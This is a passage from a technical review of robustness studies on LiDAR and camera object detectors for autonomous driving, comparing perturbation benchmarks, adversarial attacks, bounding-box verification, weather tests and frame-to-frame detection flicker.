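Most LiDAR detectors can't process a loose set of points directly, so they first sort the points into a grid. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) explains that some detectors use voxels, which are small 3D boxes, and others use pillars, which are columns with no vertical divisions. The network summarises the points in each cell as a list of numbers and then processes the grid much like an image.

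The sorting step is abrupt. If the cells are 16 cm wide and a point lies half a millimetre from a boundary, a 1 mm movement can put it in the next cell and change both cells' summaries. The detector PointPillars calls its cells pillars and summarises each one by keeping the largest value of each feature. If three points in a pillar have the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 for one feature and the third point leaves, the pillar's value drops from 0.9 to 0.3. If a pillar's only point leaves, the pillar becomes empty.

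In a camera network, the pixel values at least change gradually before the network processes them. Here the jump occurs at the network's input.

A point that moves 1 mm at right angles to a cell boundary has a 1 in 160 chance of crossing it. With 30 points on the pedestrian, a point changes cells in about one 1 mm step in five. Random error of 2 cm in the same direction moves a point by 1.6 cm on average, which puts about one point in ten in the wrong cell, or about three points per scan for the pedestrian at 50 m.

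### SORBET: errors taken from data sheets

The most relevant experiment on ordinary sensor error is by Pham, Yang and Yang (2025), in *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*. Their software, SORBET, alters recorded point clouds by amounts taken from LiDAR data sheets and from earlier measurements of how an object's colour affects its returns. They applied 15 variants of these perturbations to 3,769 frames from the KITTI driving dataset, one at a time. The main kinds were:

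- **Range error.** Each selected point moves by at most 2 cm in total, in a random direction. The points are either all those in the frame or only those on labelled obstacles. In a third version, the selected points on an obstacle all move the same way.
- **Range error that grows with distance.** Obstacle points move by up to 2.5 cm within 30 m, 4 cm up to 60 m and 8 cm beyond that.
- **Missing points.** The software removes one point in 10,000, a rate based on the data sheet's figure for false points.
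- **Changed reflectivity.** Obstacles lose 60% of their points, roughly as if a white car had become black, or gain 67%.

Pham and colleagues tested the detector in version 5.5 of Apollo, Baidu's automated driving software, and four published detectors. Of these four, PointRCNN works on the points directly, while PointPillars, Voxel R-CNN and TED sort them into cells. The table gives the change in the number of detected obstacles as a share of the number in the original frames. For the 2 cm shifts, it gives the highest result from three random distributions. The column for missing points comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, an earlier version of the study.

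| Detector | All points move up to 2 cm | Obstacle points move up to 2 cm the same way | At most two points removed | 60% of obstacle points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0% | 20.8% |
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 11.7% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 6.4% | 5.9% | 0% | 15.0% |
| TED | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0% | 9.8% |
| Apollo 5.5 | 6.8% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 20.1% |

The third column is the closest published equivalent of moving an object slightly while the background stays still. The match is imperfect because the points move with the obstacle, whereas when a real pedestrian moves, the beams stay where they are and hit slightly different parts of the body. The shift is also up to 20 times larger than a millimetre.

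PointRCNN was the most sensitive detector even though it doesn't use a grid, so cell boundaries can't be the only cause of instability. TED was the least sensitive, which Pham and colleagues attribute to its use of additional depth information. But TED and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars, which return more points than pedestrians do, so the ranking partly reflects which objects each detector detects.

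#### How much of the change is real

The detector may still report an obstacle that drops out of these counts. A car counts as detected only if the IoU of its predicted and true boxes is at least 0.7, and the typical IoU in this experiment was between 0.7 and 0.8. For a car 4 m long, shifting the predicted box 6 cm further from the true one along the road can lower the IoU from 0.71 to 0.69, so that the car counts as lost.

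Pham and colleagues also report that a 2 cm shift changes the position and size of the detectors' boxes by five to eight times as much. According to the earlier version, however, they calculated the median only over deviations of more than 10 cm, so it would be at least five times 2 cm whatever the detector did. The share of obstacles that moved by more than 10 cm is more informative. When all points shifted by up to 2 cm, this share ranged from 0% to 1.7% for TED and from 14.1% to 19.1% for PointRCNN, so most boxes stayed within 10 cm of their original position.

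The full results include some puzzling zeros. When obstacle points moved by random amounts of up to 2 cm, none of PointPillars' 13,296 detections changed if the amounts followed a uniform distribution, but 391 changed if they followed a normal distribution with the same limit. Pham and colleagues suggest that detections also depend on points outside the labelled boxes. That may explain why moving only the obstacle's points has less effect, but not why the two distributions gave different results when applied to the same points.

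The KITTI recordings already contain the sensor's own error, so adding up to 2 cm more makes the point clouds noisier than the real sensor's output. The results therefore probably overstate the effect of ordinary error on that sensor. A researcher could measure that effect directly, without artificial noise, by parking a vehicle in front of a motionless mannequin, recording a few thousand scans and counting how often the detection appears or disappears from one scan to the next.

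#### Removing two points

The study claims that removing two points can noticeably reduce the number of detections. The evidence comes mainly from Apollo's detector, where 245 of 9,777 detections changed. The output of three other detectors didn't change at all. For the fifth, PointRCNN, 17 of 13,047 detections changed, but its output also differed by four to seven obstacles between runs on identical input.

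Pham and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Apollo's detector combines the confidence of all the points in a region and discards the region if the result is below a threshold, so a single missing point can change whether the region is kept. Camera detections with scores close to the detection threshold have the same weakness.

However, Apollo's other results suggest that its output may vary even without a perturbation. Removing at most two points moved 12.5% of its obstacles by more than 10 cm, while shifting all of the 100,000 or more points in a frame moved about 16%. Two points are unlikely to have three-quarters of the effect of a whole disturbed frame. It is more likely that most of these deviations also occur between runs on unchanged data, but the study doesn't report how much Apollo's output varies between such runs. Without that baseline, the 245 changed detections can't be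 attributed to the missing points.

#### The effect on trajectory prediction

The study also examined how detection errors affect the predicted paths of other road users. Pham and colleagues collected the position errors that Apollo's detector made on obstacles within 10 m and added them to otherwise correct position histories. The middle half of the errors stayed within a few centimetres, but the largest was 5.9 m. They gave the altered histories to two predictors, running Trajectron++, a research network, on 150 recorded scenes and Apollo's predictor in a simulator with one car travelling in a parallel lane.

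Trajectron++'s average prediction error was about as large as the error in the positions it received, and never exceeded 16 cm. Apollo's average sideways error was less than 30 cm. In the worst 1% of cases, when every third position was wrong by 3 cm sideways and 9 cm lengthwise, the sideways error at the end of the predicted path reached 14 cm for Trajectron++ and 77 cm for Apollo. A car in the middle of the next lane is about 94 cm from the lane line, so even a 77 cm error wouldn't make it appear to change lanes.

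Apollo made larger errors when every position was wrong by the same amount. With a constant shift of 6 cm sideways and 2 cm lengthwise, its predicted path ended 1.14 m too far to the side and, according to the earlier version, nearly 22 m off lengthwise. A constant shift leaves the car's apparent speed and direction unchanged, so the predicted path should move by only 6 cm, as it did with Trajectron++. Apollo's predictions fluctuated considerably between runs, so Pham and colleagues ran each case 20 times and averaged similar runs. Without a figure for the spread among unperturbed runs, readers cannot tell how much of the 22 m comes from the shift.

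The study's largest sideways error, 9.77 m, occurred when Pham and colleagues simulated a missed detection by repeating an obstacle's previous position for one frame, rather than when they applied a 2 cm shift. The simulated miss also caused a large sideways error in the average case, 1.82 m over the path. A tracker that fills the gap with a predicted position, as Taherin and colleagues' does, should avoid much of this error. Still, the result suggests that an intermittent detection can disturb prediction more than a slightly misplaced box. In some of the worst cases, Apollo stopped briefly and unnecessarily but kept its planned path.

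#### Retraining

Pham and colleagues retrained three of the detectors on a mixture of one-third original and two-thirds perturbed frames. For shifts of up to 2 cm, retraining reduced the number of changed detections by 0.8% to 10.6%, so most of the instability remained. Training with 60% of the obstacle points missing helped the detectors find 6.5% to 10.8% more obstacles in thinned point clouds, but they found 4.4% to 5.1% fewer in the original point clouds.

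A more selective approach may work better. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) used seven detectors to measure how much corruption changed each sample's confidence scores and boxes, then ordered the training samples by that measure. AP on corrupted point clouds rose by 4.03 points on average. This gain in accuracy on visibly degraded data doesn't show that detections became steadier under millimetre changes.

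### Hi-ALPS: five levels of perturbation

When a detector fails under attack, the cause may be a fragile detector or a very strong attack. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, tried to separate these causes with a graded series of perturbations that require no knowledge of the network. The higher levels increasingly target an object's outline, on the theory that its outer points matter most. The researchers tested six detectors on KITTI: PointPillars, PointRCNN, Part-A², PV-RCNN, SECOND and VoxSeT. At each level, they altered 25% or 50% of the points on every object the detector had found.

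| Level | Change to the selected points | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | random points move in random directions | about 2 cm for a pedestrian, 4.5 cm for a car |
| 2 | random points move towards the object's centre | about 1 m for a pedestrian, 2.2 m for a car |
| 3 | outer points move towards the object's centre | the same as level 2 |
| 4 | random points added or removed | – |
| 5 | outer points added or removed | – |

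Under the experiment's rules, a point at level 1 can move by 1% of the diagonal of the object's box. The diagonal is about 2 m for a pedestrian and 4.5 m for a car, so the point can move about 2 cm on a pedestrian and 4.5 cm on a car. At levels 2 and 3, it can move all the way to the centre.

None of the six detectors changed significantly at level 1. When half the points were altered, mAP fell to around 75% of its original value at level 2 and to less than half at level 5. All six first failed at level 2, so the level at which they failed is of little use for ranking them, but PointRCNN and PV-RCNN tended to lose the least accuracy from level 2 upwards. Pedestrians were the most vulnerable class because they have the fewest points.

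Level 1 is the only level that resembles ordinary range error. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari argue that the other levels could also occur naturally, for instance when snow hides random points or a passing leaf hides half a car. That is reasonable for missing points, but vibration and range error push points in all directions, and neither would move half of a pedestrian's points towards the middle of the body. A failure at level 2 or 3 is therefore weak evidence of how a detector responds to a small displacement.

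The result at level 1 seems to contradict SORBET, in which PointRCNN changed about a tenth of its detections when obstacle points moved by up to 2 cm. But the two studies used different measures, and mAP can stay steady even when a detector loses individual objects, as in the invented example of detectors A and B. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari also counted individual losses, but they kept every box with a score of at least 0.1. At that threshold, an object whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 still counts as detected.

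Both studies found signs that detectors rely on an object's surroundings. When Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari also altered points just outside the boxes, accuracy fell further for all six detectors. But points could also move farther in the larger region, so the surroundings may not account for all of the additional drop.

Random noise reduces accuracy once it is large enough. *PointSlice* (2025) added noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm or 10 cm to each coordinate, and both detectors it compared got worse. At the lower setting, a point moves by about 8 cm on average, four times SORBET's maximum. In *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion* (2025), the mAP of the detector HEDNet fell from 66.6 at a noise level of 0.01 to 58.5 at 0.05 and 1.0 at 0.15. These levels refer to the network's rescaled input, so they don't translate directly into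 centimetres.

### Deliberately chosen changes

In July 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues used five attacks designed for LiDAR detectors to compare two recent detectors, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D, with two older ones, PointPillars and CenterPoint. Four were white-box attacks, which use the network's internal calculations to find the most damaging change. The fifth was a black-box attack, which searches by trial and error using only the network's output. The table shows how much of their AP the detectors lost for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists on the nuScenes dataset. It omits the white-box attack that targets the network's internal features.

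| Detector | Cells | Points shifted | Points added | Points removed | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (older) | voxels | 85.8% | 21.9% | 31.7% | 0.9% |
| FocalFormer3D (recent) | voxels | 81.5% | 31.8% | 34.8% | 2.6% |
| PillarNeSt (recent) | pillars | 38.9% | 54.8% | 41.1% | 0.4% |
| PointPillars (older) | pillars | 23.9% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 1.0% |

The newer detectors were more accurate on clean data but no more resistant to attack. The paper's main text describes the shifts as subtle but doesn't give their size in centimetres, so the losses can't be compared directly with those from SORBET's 2 cm shifts. Even if the shifts were the same size, the losses would measure something different, because an attacker moves each point in the direction that does the most harm, whereas the effects of random shifts mostly cancel out.

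Chandorkar and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector got the class wrong or its confidence fell below a threshold of 0.15. The shifting attack succeeded on 70.2% of the objects originally detected, averaged over the four detectors. Raising the threshold to 0.25 increased that only to 74.2%. The attack evidently pushed most scores far below the threshold, whereas small random errors mainly affect objects whose scores are already close to it.

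The black-box attack had little effect, but one weak attack is not enough to establish Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks in general. Hi-ALPS, which also used no internal information about the detectors, reduced accuracy by a quarter or more from level 2 upwards, though with much larger movements.

They also conclude that voxel-based detectors are more sensitive to shifted points than pillar-based ones. One reason could be that a pillar has no horizontal boundaries, so a point that moves up or down stays in the same cell. But they chose the shifting attack partly because it is effective against voxels, and they chose the attack that adds points for its effect on pillars. The choice of attack may have produced some of the difference.

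Other experiments don't support a general rule. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), which attacked detectors on KITTI and on data from CARLA, found the opposite: the voxel-based SECOND was less sensitive to shifted points than a pillar-based detector. Under SORBET's random shifts of up to 2 cm, the pillar-based PointPillars and the voxel-based Voxel R-CNN changed similar shares of their detections in two of the three distributions. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari also found no clear link between a detector's design and its robustness. The type of cell doesn't reliably predict how steady a LiDAR detector will be under ordinary range error, so engineers who need that steadiness will have to measure each candidate.

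## How detectors respond to image noise

Camera noise changes many pixels by a brightness level or two between photographs of a motionless street. To find out how much pixel change a detector tolerates, researchers can add random noise and count the failures, search for the most harmful change of a given size, or try to prove mathematically that no change up to that size does harm. These methods can give very different results for the same detector, so a claim that it tolerates changes of "up to 4 levels" is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

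### Local robustness

All three methods examine the same condition. Start with an image x₀ in which the detector finds a pedestrian, and allow every pixel value to change by at most ε. The detector is locally robust at x₀ if every image x within this limit satisfies

IoU(predicted box in x, true box) ≥ 0.5.

A stricter version also requires the right class and a confidence score above the detection threshold. The condition is "local" because it covers only slight variations of one image, so a detector that satisfies it for one photograph may violate it for the next.

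Suppose the condition holds for an image up to 1 level and fails beyond that. Testing with random noise would probably give a much higher limit, perhaps 12 levels, because it samples only a few of the possible images and rarely hits a harmful one. If none of 1,000 noisy copies causes a failure, the failure rate under that noise is very likely below 0.3%, but harmful images may still exist.

A search might find a failure at 1.5 levels, which proves that the true limit is lower than that. A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a failure, because a better search might find one. A proof might rule out failures only up to 0.2 levels, since verifiers often have to allow for cases that can't occur, as in the MetaRoom benchmark. Together, these results would place the true limit between 0.2 and 1.5 levels.

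As with shifted LiDAR points, random changes to pixels largely cancel out, while changes chosen by a search add up. A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values. Suppose that changing any one of them by one level moves the pedestrian's score up or down by the same tiny amount, s. If every value changes by one level at random, the typical effect on the score is s times the square root of 1,228,800, or about 1,100 s. A search can choose the direction of each change so that they all move the score the same way, for a total of 1,228,800 s. In real networks, some pixels affect the score far more than others, so the ratio between the searched and random effects is smaller, but it can still be large.

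When a pedestrian moves 1 mm, the image changes only along the pedestrian's outline, and the change is neither random nor chosen to do harm. For the pedestrian 20 m away in the earlier example, the step changes about 12 edge pixels by 160 levels or about 204 edge pixels by ten levels, depending on the renderer. The usual measure of a change's overall size is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared change across all pixels. In an image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, the 1 mm step comes to between 0.1 and 0.4 levels, less than ordinary camera noise. But changes along the outline are the most likely to affect the pedestrian's score, so a test with noise spread evenly over the image can underestimate the effect of the step.

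### Random and searched noise of equal size

In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) directly compared how random noise and white-box attacks affect detection in driving images. They trained the detector Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, then altered the test images with two kinds of noise and four kinds of attack. The attacks made the detector miss objects, report objects that weren't there, misclassify objects or make more errors in general. The researchers measured the strength of each alteration by its root mean square, which ranged from 0.25 to 16, apparently in brightness levels.

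Random noise had no effect on AP until the strength reached 4, and only a slight effect beyond that. The attacks reduced AP steadily as their strength increased. The contrast was greater on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, where noise did not reduce AP at strengths up to 2, while attacks with a strength of 4 or more brought it close to zero.

The comparison is fair to random noise because the attacks changed each value by at most the stated strength, which means the root mean square of their changes couldn't exceed it. Salt-and-pepper noise, one of the two kinds used, turns scattered pixels black or white. At a strength of 4, it affects very roughly one pixel in a thousand.

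A detector's output can change even when its AP stays constant, as the example of detectors A and B showed. Görnhardt and colleagues didn't count lost and regained objects, and their purpose didn't require it.

One approach to helping the vehicle notice altered images replaces the network's usual class output with a longer code that contains redundant information. Contradictions within the code can then reveal a disturbance. The change hardly affected accuracy on unaltered BDD100K images, with an average precision (AP) of 32.3 compared with 32.8 for the ordinary version.

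Given one clean and one altered image, the monitor ranked the altered one as more suspicious 83.0% of the time when the attack invented objects, but only 57.1% when the attack removed them. For Gaussian noise, the most common kind of random noise, the figure was 50.1%, no better than chance. Such a monitor is therefore unlikely to warn the vehicle that camera noise is about to make a pedestrian's detection flicker.

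### The "butterfly effect"

Changing one part of an image can also alter what a detector finds in another part. Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022) demonstrated this on KITTI street images in *Butterfly Effect Attack*. In their main experiment, they altered only the right half of each image and looked for changes in the detections in the left half.

The researchers ran a black-box attack, which needs no access to a detector's internal workings. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of random alterations and repeatedly combines and modifies the best ones. Alterations ranked higher if they were smaller, disrupted detection more and lay farther from any detected object. To avoid drawing conclusions from a single network, the researchers trained 25 copies each of YOLOv5 and DETR from different random starting points and tested each copy on 16 images.

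In the untouched half of the image, boxes shrank, bicycles went undetected and the detector reported a person who wasn't there. It also found some objects it had missed in the original image, so the effect wasn't always harmful.

DETR was more susceptible than YOLOv5, and smaller changes to the image did more damage to its output. On one image, a clearly visible disturbance barely changed YOLOv5's output, while a very small one made DETR shrink the box around a car on the opposite side of the image. Doan and colleagues suggest that attention is responsible, because it directly connects any two regions of an image. That is plausible, but the two detectors differ in many other ways, and the experiment didn't isolate attention. Both designs date from 2020, so the ranking may not hold for current detectors.

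The size of the damage is hard to judge from their measure. For each box in the original output, they took the highest IoU with any new box of the same class, then averaged the results. Small alterations lowered this average from 1 to about 0.6, which could mean that 40% of the objects vanished or that all of them remained but with misplaced boxes. Invented objects don't lower the score, because it covers only the original boxes.

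Doan and colleagues don't report the smallest alteration in brightness levels, so their results can't be compared with a 1 mm step. They also don't report whether random noise of the same size in one half of the image would affect the other half. Their experiment shows that distant pixels can influence a detection, but not how often this happens in ordinary driving.

The possibility still matters for the design of a millimetre experiment. A researcher who moves a pedestrian would normally record only that pedestrian's score, but it would take almost no extra work to record the scores of all the other objects, including a parked car across the street whose own pixels haven't changed.

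### Proving how far a box can move

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, developed IBP IoU, later known as VerifIoU, a method for proving the local robustness of bounding boxes. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and their main example is a network that locates the runway as an aircraft comes in to land.

An existing verifier first takes the permitted range of every pixel and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network can produce, ending with a range for each of the box's four edges. IBP IoU then calculates the lowest IoU with the true box that any box within these ranges could have. If that value is at least 0.5, this proves the condition.

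The second step is quick because moving an edge away from its true position always lowers IoU, wherever the other three edges are. In the worst box, each edge is therefore at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 boxes to check.

If a true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and each predicted edge can be off by up to 4 pixels, the worst case is the smallest predicted box, 32 × 92 pixels. Its IoU with the true box is 2,944 / 4,000 = 0.74, so the proof succeeds.

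A cruder calculation would find separate limits for the overlap and for the size of the predicted box. It would combine the smallest overlap, 2,944 pixels, with the largest box, 48 × 108 = 5,184 pixels, although no single box has both. This gives

2,944 / (4,000 + 5,184 − 2,944) = 0.47,

and the proof fails even though nothing is wrong with the network. Cohen and colleagues used a calculation of this kind as their baseline, and their exact version performed better.

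#### How small the networks and limits are

The runway network takes images of 256 × 256 pixels. It has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, each with a stride of two, followed by three fully connected layers. It has about 17 million weights, nearly all in the first fully connected layer. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 40 synthetic images of the runway at Reykjavík's domestic airport, seen in clear weather from roughly 0.6 to 2 km away. A second, smaller network located handwritten digits on a black background.

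Both networks always output exactly one box. They have no confidence score, detection threshold or non-maximum suppression, so they can't drop an object from a list of detections. A proof about such a network covers badly placed boxes but not discarded ones, and a small change is most likely to make a detector miss a pedestrian by causing it to discard the box.

The permitted noise was also very small. Its limit rose in equal steps to 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about half a brightness level. The smallest non-zero limit was roughly 0.05 levels. Uniform changes in brightness could reach 0.02, or about five levels. These are easier to verify because all the pixels change together, so there are far fewer possible images.

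The largest limit, half a level, is less than ordinary camera noise and far too small to cover movement. The ten-level change at the example pedestrian's edge is about 20 times that limit. Raising the limit to ten levels for every pixel would admit many images that no moving pedestrian produces, so a useful proof would have to describe the movement itself, as MetaRoom does for the movement of its camera.

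### The strength at which detection first fails

There is no obvious way to measure fog or glare in brightness levels, so researchers have to invent a scale. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) simulated fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, brightness and darkness, each on a scale from 0% to 100%. They used 100 photographs, 60 of them from dashcams, and increased each condition in steps of 2.5%.

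A photograph's first failure coefficient is the lowest strength of the condition at which the detector's output no longer matches its output on the original. Two outputs match if they have the same class and their boxes overlap enough. The coefficient is averaged over all the photographs, and a higher average is better because the condition has to get worse before the output changes.

Faster R-CNN averaged 71.9% over the seven conditions, compared with 43.5% for YOLOv11s, 43.0% for YOLOv5s and 39.6% for Detectron2. The ranking isn't strictly a comparison of designs, because Detectron2 is a software library that includes Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN never failed in the brightness test, while YOLOv11s averaged 25.0%, and this difference alone accounts for more than a third of the gap between their overall averages.

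The measure is interesting for studying volatility because a single flip counts as a failure. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian at a fog strength of 20%, finds the same pedestrian again at 22.5% and keeps finding them up to 80%. The first failure is at 20%, even though that one miss would barely lower the detector's measured accuracy. Pettersen and Zhu leave open whether detectors recover in this way, but they could find out with the images they already have by continuing past the first failure and counting how often the result flips.

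Pettersen and Zhu's snow results show why the simulated weather needs checking first. The confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply between 0% and 2.5%, then gradually recovered as the snow got heavier. Because all four followed this pattern, Pettersen and Zhu attribute it to the software that draws the snow. The low first-failure scores in snow, 19.3% for YOLOv5s and 15.1% for YOLOv11s, may therefore reflect that software more than the detectors.

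They also considered only the best-recognised object in each image. If two cars have nearly equal scores and a little fog reverses their order, the measure would record a failure even though the detector still finds both.

#### From clean scores to driving

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) conducted the widest survey of ordinary image changes, in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They collected 38 kinds of change from the literature, including noise, blur, weather and colour shifts, and kept 32 for testing. They rejected changes that made the image invalid as a driving scene, such as turning the road upside down, and one that took too long to compute.

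*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) used five strengths for each kind of change. Three people independently increased the effect until they could no longer tell how to drive in the scene. The maximum was just below that point, and the other levels divided the range evenly. Even the weakest level is about a fifth of the way to an unreadable image, so these tests are much coarser than a 1 mm step.

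Lambertenghi and colleagues tested SegFormer, a component that assigns a class to every pixel, and DAVE-2, a complete driving system whose network steers and controls the speed directly from camera images. Neither is an object detector. The researchers scored SegFormer by IoU, the overlap between its labels and the correct ones. DAVE-2 drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

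| Change | SegFormer, average IoU | DAVE-2 success, Udacity | DAVE-2 success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise (black and white pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise was among the most harmful changes for SegFormer and among the least harmful for DAVE-2. Snow had little effect on SegFormer but caused most of the drives in one simulator to fail. DAVE-2 doesn't use SegFormer's output, so the table doesn't show whether component tests can predict driving failures. Testing that would require measuring both a detector and a vehicle that relies on it.

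SegFormer's IoU fell from 0.64 at the weakest level of Gaussian noise to 0.23 at the strongest.

Image degradation reduces detectors' accuracy less on large objects than on small ones. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors on blurred, distorted and pixelated photographs. The detectors kept more of their accuracy on objects of at least 96 × 96 pixels than on those of at most 32 × 32 pixels, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The mildest pixelation halved the image's resolution, but accuracy began to fall only at about an eighth of the original resolution. The example pedestrian is 102 pixels tall at 20 m but only 41 at 50 m, so degradation probably affects the detection of distant pedestrians more.

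### Retraining on altered images

Lambertenghi and colleagues trained SegFormer and DAVE-2 for one more pass on altered images, and both networks then performed better in simulated fog and rain. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. The share of drives DAVE-2 completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain.

Some of this gain may come from the new roads in the additional images, which the networks hadn't seen before, rather than from the alterations. Performance also improved in clear weather, from an IoU of 0.66 to 0.72 for SegFormer and from 64% to 78% of drives for DAVE-2. Training a control network on unaltered images of the same new roads would have separated the two effects.

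The largest reported gain in success rate, from 5% to 85% in dark, overcast conditions, looks like a misprint. DAVE-2 failed seven times in those conditions before retraining, which would be a success rate of 50%, judging by the other rows of the results.

Retraining didn't make the driving smoother. In clear weather, a measure of how much the car wandered within its lane rose from 2.3% to 5.2%, counting only successful drives. The retrained network completed more drives, perhaps including some on harder roads, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, a network can fail less often without driving more steadily, so the two should be measured separately.

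Pettersen and Zhu found that more retraining doesn't always improve a detector. They tested four versions of a detector that locates traffic cones for an autonomous racing car. The original, which had no weather training, had an average first failure of 83.9%. The next version, trained on simulated weather and additional pictures of orange cones, reached 89.6%, but two further rounds of training brought no improvement. In snow, the original did better than all the retrained versions, with 72.4% compared with 69.7% for the best of them.

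None of these experiments measured flips under weak noise, so the effect of heavy-fog training on them would have to be tested directly. The training could raise a distant pedestrian's score well above the detection threshold, which would also reduce flips, or it could leave more scores near the threshold.

### Why a single safe limit can mislead

Pettersen and Zhu suggest using their averages as limits for safe operation. Faster R-CNN first fails in fog at an average strength of about 70%, so they consider it dangerous to rely on the detector above that strength. But if the first failures are spread evenly around the average, the output has already changed in half of the photographs at that strength. For Detectron2 in fog, the standard deviation was 25.1 percentage points, so the detector first failed on many photographs at strengths far below the average. A safety limit should be based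 on the earliest failures, for example the strength at which the detector has failed on 1% of photographs, and 100 photographs are too few to estimate that reliably.

A limit can also depend on what the vehicle is doing. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) examined this in *When and How Severely* using Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation, without an explicit object list. They altered 1,996 recorded clips with fog, brightness changes and Gaussian noise. The weakest noise had a standard deviation of 10. If the unit is brightness levels, that is about five times the camera noise in the earlier example.

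The safe limit was defined as the strongest noise at which the average error of the planned path stayed within 15% of its normal value. This limit was 50 for all the clips together and ranged from 30 to 70 (the strongest noise tested) for individual situations.

| Situation | Clips | Limit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| Keeping to a lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 |
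| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Stopping at a sign or signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 is unnecessarily strict for four situations and too lenient for moving around an obstacle, which requires precise positioning. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap widely and the conclusion about moving around an obstacle rests on seven clips. Across the clips with a labelled situation, the average error at a noise level of 70 was 2.214 m, only 5 mm above the maximum allowed (2.209 m). If it had been within the maximum, the overall limit would have been 70 as well.

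Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that the altered images changed the model's written explanation in about a third of the tests, and that the planned path moved much further in those cases than in the rest. They sorted these 5,443 cases into six bands by the size of the deviation. The lowest band, with minor wobbles, contained 35% of the cases, and the top two together contained about 5%. The bands measure changes in the path, not the strength of the noise, so the same noise can produce a case in any of them.

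Two alterations with similar average deviations can carry different risks. With the strongest noise, 7.5% of cases were in the top two bands, compared with 4.9% for brightened images. The driving situation made a larger difference. When the vehicle had to stop at a sign or signal, 11.8% of cases were in the top two bands, compared with 2.9% when it had to keep to a lane, although stopping had the higher noise limit.

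Part of that difference comes from how it is measured. If the model plans to drive on instead of stopping, the two paths soon end up far apart, whereas a mistake in lane keeping usually moves the path by a metre or two. The study also has no collision data, and a large deviation isn't necessarily dangerous.

The six bands may be convenient divisions of a continuous range rather than six distinct kinds of failure. Priyadershi and Frtunikj found them by fitting a sum of bell curves to the deviations, and such a fit needs several curves for any smooth distribution with a long tail. Even if the bands are not distinct, the objection to a single limit on average error still holds, because the average can stay within the limit when a few errors are very large.

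## Unstable detections in recorded video and on test tracks

Recordings from real cameras contain lens blur, sensor noise, flickering lamps, video compression and automatic exposure adjustments, which simulators leave out or only approximate. If a detection appears and disappears in such a recording, jagged edges produced by a renderer can't be the cause.

Researchers cannot change one thing at a time in recorded video. In the thirtieth of a second between two frames, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves about 47 mm. The light may also change, the sensor produces new noise, and the compression software encodes the picture differently. Researchers can therefore use a recording to establish that a detector is unstable, but they can seldom identify the cause from it.

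### Two video studies from 2022

Two studies published in 2022 measured this instability in ordinary video. They tested detectors dating from about 2015 to 2020, so their percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current detectors.

Tung and colleagues compared neighbouring frames by counting the objects present in both. The consistency of a pair of frames is

(shared objects − objects detected in only one frame) / shared objects.

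If two people appear in both frames and the detector loses one of them, the consistency is 50%. The score for a whole video is the average over all pairs of neighbouring frames, so it is essentially 100% minus the flip rate. The measure requires video in which every person has a permanent identity label, so the researchers used eleven videos from the MOT Challenge, a benchmark for tracking software.

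At a detection threshold of 0.7, the consistency of Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video. The two-stage detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, were more consistent and more accurate than the other two.

At 30 frames a second, a consistency of 97.1% means that a person's detection appears or disappears about 0.9 times a second on average. At 83.2%, this happens about five times a second. A few people with scores near 0.7 may account for most of these flips. Some flips may also not be detector errors, for example when one person walks behind another.

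Tung and colleagues then altered the images before detection to see which corrections would help. The table gives the range of results across the four detectors, in percentage points.

| Correction | Change in consistency | Change in accuracy (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing away noise | −0.6 to 0 | −1.1 to +2.4 |
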